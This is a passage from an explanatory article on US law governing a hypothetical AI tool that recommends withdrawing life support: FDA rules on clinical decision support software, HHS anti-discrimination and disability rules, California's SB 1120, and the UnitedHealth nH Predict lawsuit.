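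### How the tool could escape American device rules

In the United States, the first question is whether the tool is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition in 2016. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the latest version, dated 29 January, in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

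Software must meet four conditions to escape regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or the signals or patterns from instruments such as heart monitors. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. It must support a health professional's decision with recommendations, without directing it. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

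The FDA recommends that companies meet the last condition by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and on which patients. The output should also show the patient's own relevant data and flag anything missing, which would help a doctor notice that nobody had measured Weiss's bilirubin. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram doesn't meet the condition because doctors can't tell which variables most influenced its suggestions.

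Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition too, because a professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Before 2026, the agency dealt with urgency under the third condition. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) observes that moving urgency to the fourth hasn't changed the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

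Two of the FDA's examples concern predictions of death. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan. A program that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, so that staff can immediately step up care, remains a regulated device. The invented tool falls between these examples because it predicts what will happen during a hospital stay, but Weiss's team has days to consider its advice.

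The answer could therefore depend on the details of the design. The table applies the guidance to five versions of the tool, none of which the FDA has ruled on.

| Version | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks continuing, a one-week trial and withdrawal, using daily blood tests, and shows its evidence | Could escape | The doctor has options and time to review them |
| Advises only withdrawal | Device | It gives a directive where other choices are reasonable |
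| Also analyses hourly oxygen readings | Device | Repeated measurements form a pattern |
| Gives its advice directly to Clara | Device | She isn't a health professional |
| Warns that Weiss may die within hours | Device | The decision is urgent |

A company could drop the hourly readings to avoid regulation, even if they made the forecast better. The FDA also says it won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A company might claim that only one option is appropriate for patients with almost no chance of survival. It would then be building a judgement of futility into the software and, in effect, telling the regulator that Clara had nothing left to decide.

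A program that recommends rescuing Weiss is regulated because the decision is urgent, while one that recommends letting her die may not be, because that decision can wait. The FDA has good reason to worry about urgency, but doctors may also lack the information they need to review a recommendation. Even with five days, Weiss's doctor couldn't tell from the screen how many of the patients in the training data would have recovered if their treatment had continued.

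### Discrimination through a score

American discrimination law applies to a hospital that takes federal money even if its software isn't a medical device. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act that covers "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals have had to comply with that part of the rule since May 2025. They may not use such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

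The rule covers paper tools as well as AI, so it reaches further than the EU's Act and would include New York's ventilator chart. It doesn't prohibit the invented tool from using Weiss's age, as it does, but the hospital would have to consider whether the tool treats older patients unfairly. The duty to search for risky inputs is weaker where a tool measures none of the protected characteristics. SOFA, for example, doesn't include race, yet it overstated how sick Black patients were. The general ban still applies, but somebody has to discover the problem first.

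A second HHS rule from 2024, on disability, deals directly with stopping treatment. A hospital may not deny or limit a disabled person's treatment because staff believe that her life is worth less or that she would be a burden on others. It also may not withdraw a service from her on the basis of a tool that gives less value to extending disabled people's lives.

This could be the most important American limit on the invented tool, which predicts whether Weiss will get home. If her chance is low because she will probably die in hospital whatever anyone does, the advice to withdraw doesn't depend on disability. If it is low because she would survive but need permanent nursing care, the tool is counting life with a disability as a failure. Many models that predict recovery after cardiac arrest similarly group severe disability with death. A hospital that withdrew treatment based on such a category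 would be taking a legal risk, and the doctor couldn't detect the problem from a single percentage.

Weiss's values can still count. The rule doesn't require a hospital to treat a patient whose authorised representative refuses consent, so Clara may decline further treatment because her mother wouldn't have wanted to live in a nursing home. But staff may not discriminate in how they seek agreement to a withdrawal. A doctor who told Clara "the computer advises stopping" might discriminate unknowingly if the computer had scored her mother lower for needing care.

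### Decisions that the law reserves for people

None of these rules explicitly bars software from deciding to withdraw life support. California does have an explicit bar for a different decision: under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, AI used by health insurers may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

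The last requirement makes the law stronger than one that only requires a signature, because it lists what the human has to look at. A similar law for life support could require the doctor to examine the patient, consider her known wishes and consult the people close to her before acting on a program's advice. Good doctors already do all of this, and most end-of-life law calls for much of it, so the main benefit would be that skipping a step would clearly break the law.

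Other states have concentrated on insurers too. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence*, a bill modelled on a Californian law, would stop insurers from letting algorithms alone determine treatment. The American Medical Association's *Issue Brief* lists laws on insurers' use of AI in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Maryland's law requires insurers to report quarterly to the state on whether AI or another algorithm was used in decisions against patients. Regulators receive no comparable reports on how often software has contributed to a withdrawal of life support.

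Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), though several state legislatures had acted on AI's role in clinical decisions. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that much of the state activity concerns chatbots, insurers, health care providers and disclosure of AI use. Many states had considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but none of the bills had passed by the middle of the year. The House-passed version of the Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026) broadly aims to prevent harm from AI in health care. It isn't clear that any state has passed a law that names decisions about life support.

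A lawsuit over nursing care shows how a decision reserved for a human can become a formality. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. Families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, against the advice of the patients' doctors. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

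According to the complaint, employees were supposed to keep patients' stays close to the prediction and risked discipline or dismissal if they didn't. If that is true, people with formal authority to depart from the program had a strong reason not to use that authority, yet its existence would have appeared to satisfy Article 14's override requirement. California's law wouldn't have settled the matter either, because these were Medicare plans, which are governed mainly by federal rules. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending such care.

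In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the families' seven claims, mostly because Medicare law overrides them. The two claims allowed to proceed concern whether the company broke its contract with patients. The policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling didn't establish whether the families' account is true, but it suggests that an organisation can face a claim for promising a human decision and failing to provide one. A hospital that told families "your doctor always decides" might want to check that this is true in practice.

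The complaint also claims that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 20 patients in 10,000 would appeal and at least 18 would win, while 9,980 denials would stand unreviewed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how many other denials were mistaken. Still, the appeals let outsiders see that something might be wrong. A patient who has lost nursing care can ask for it back, but Weiss would need her case reviewed again before the doctor signs.
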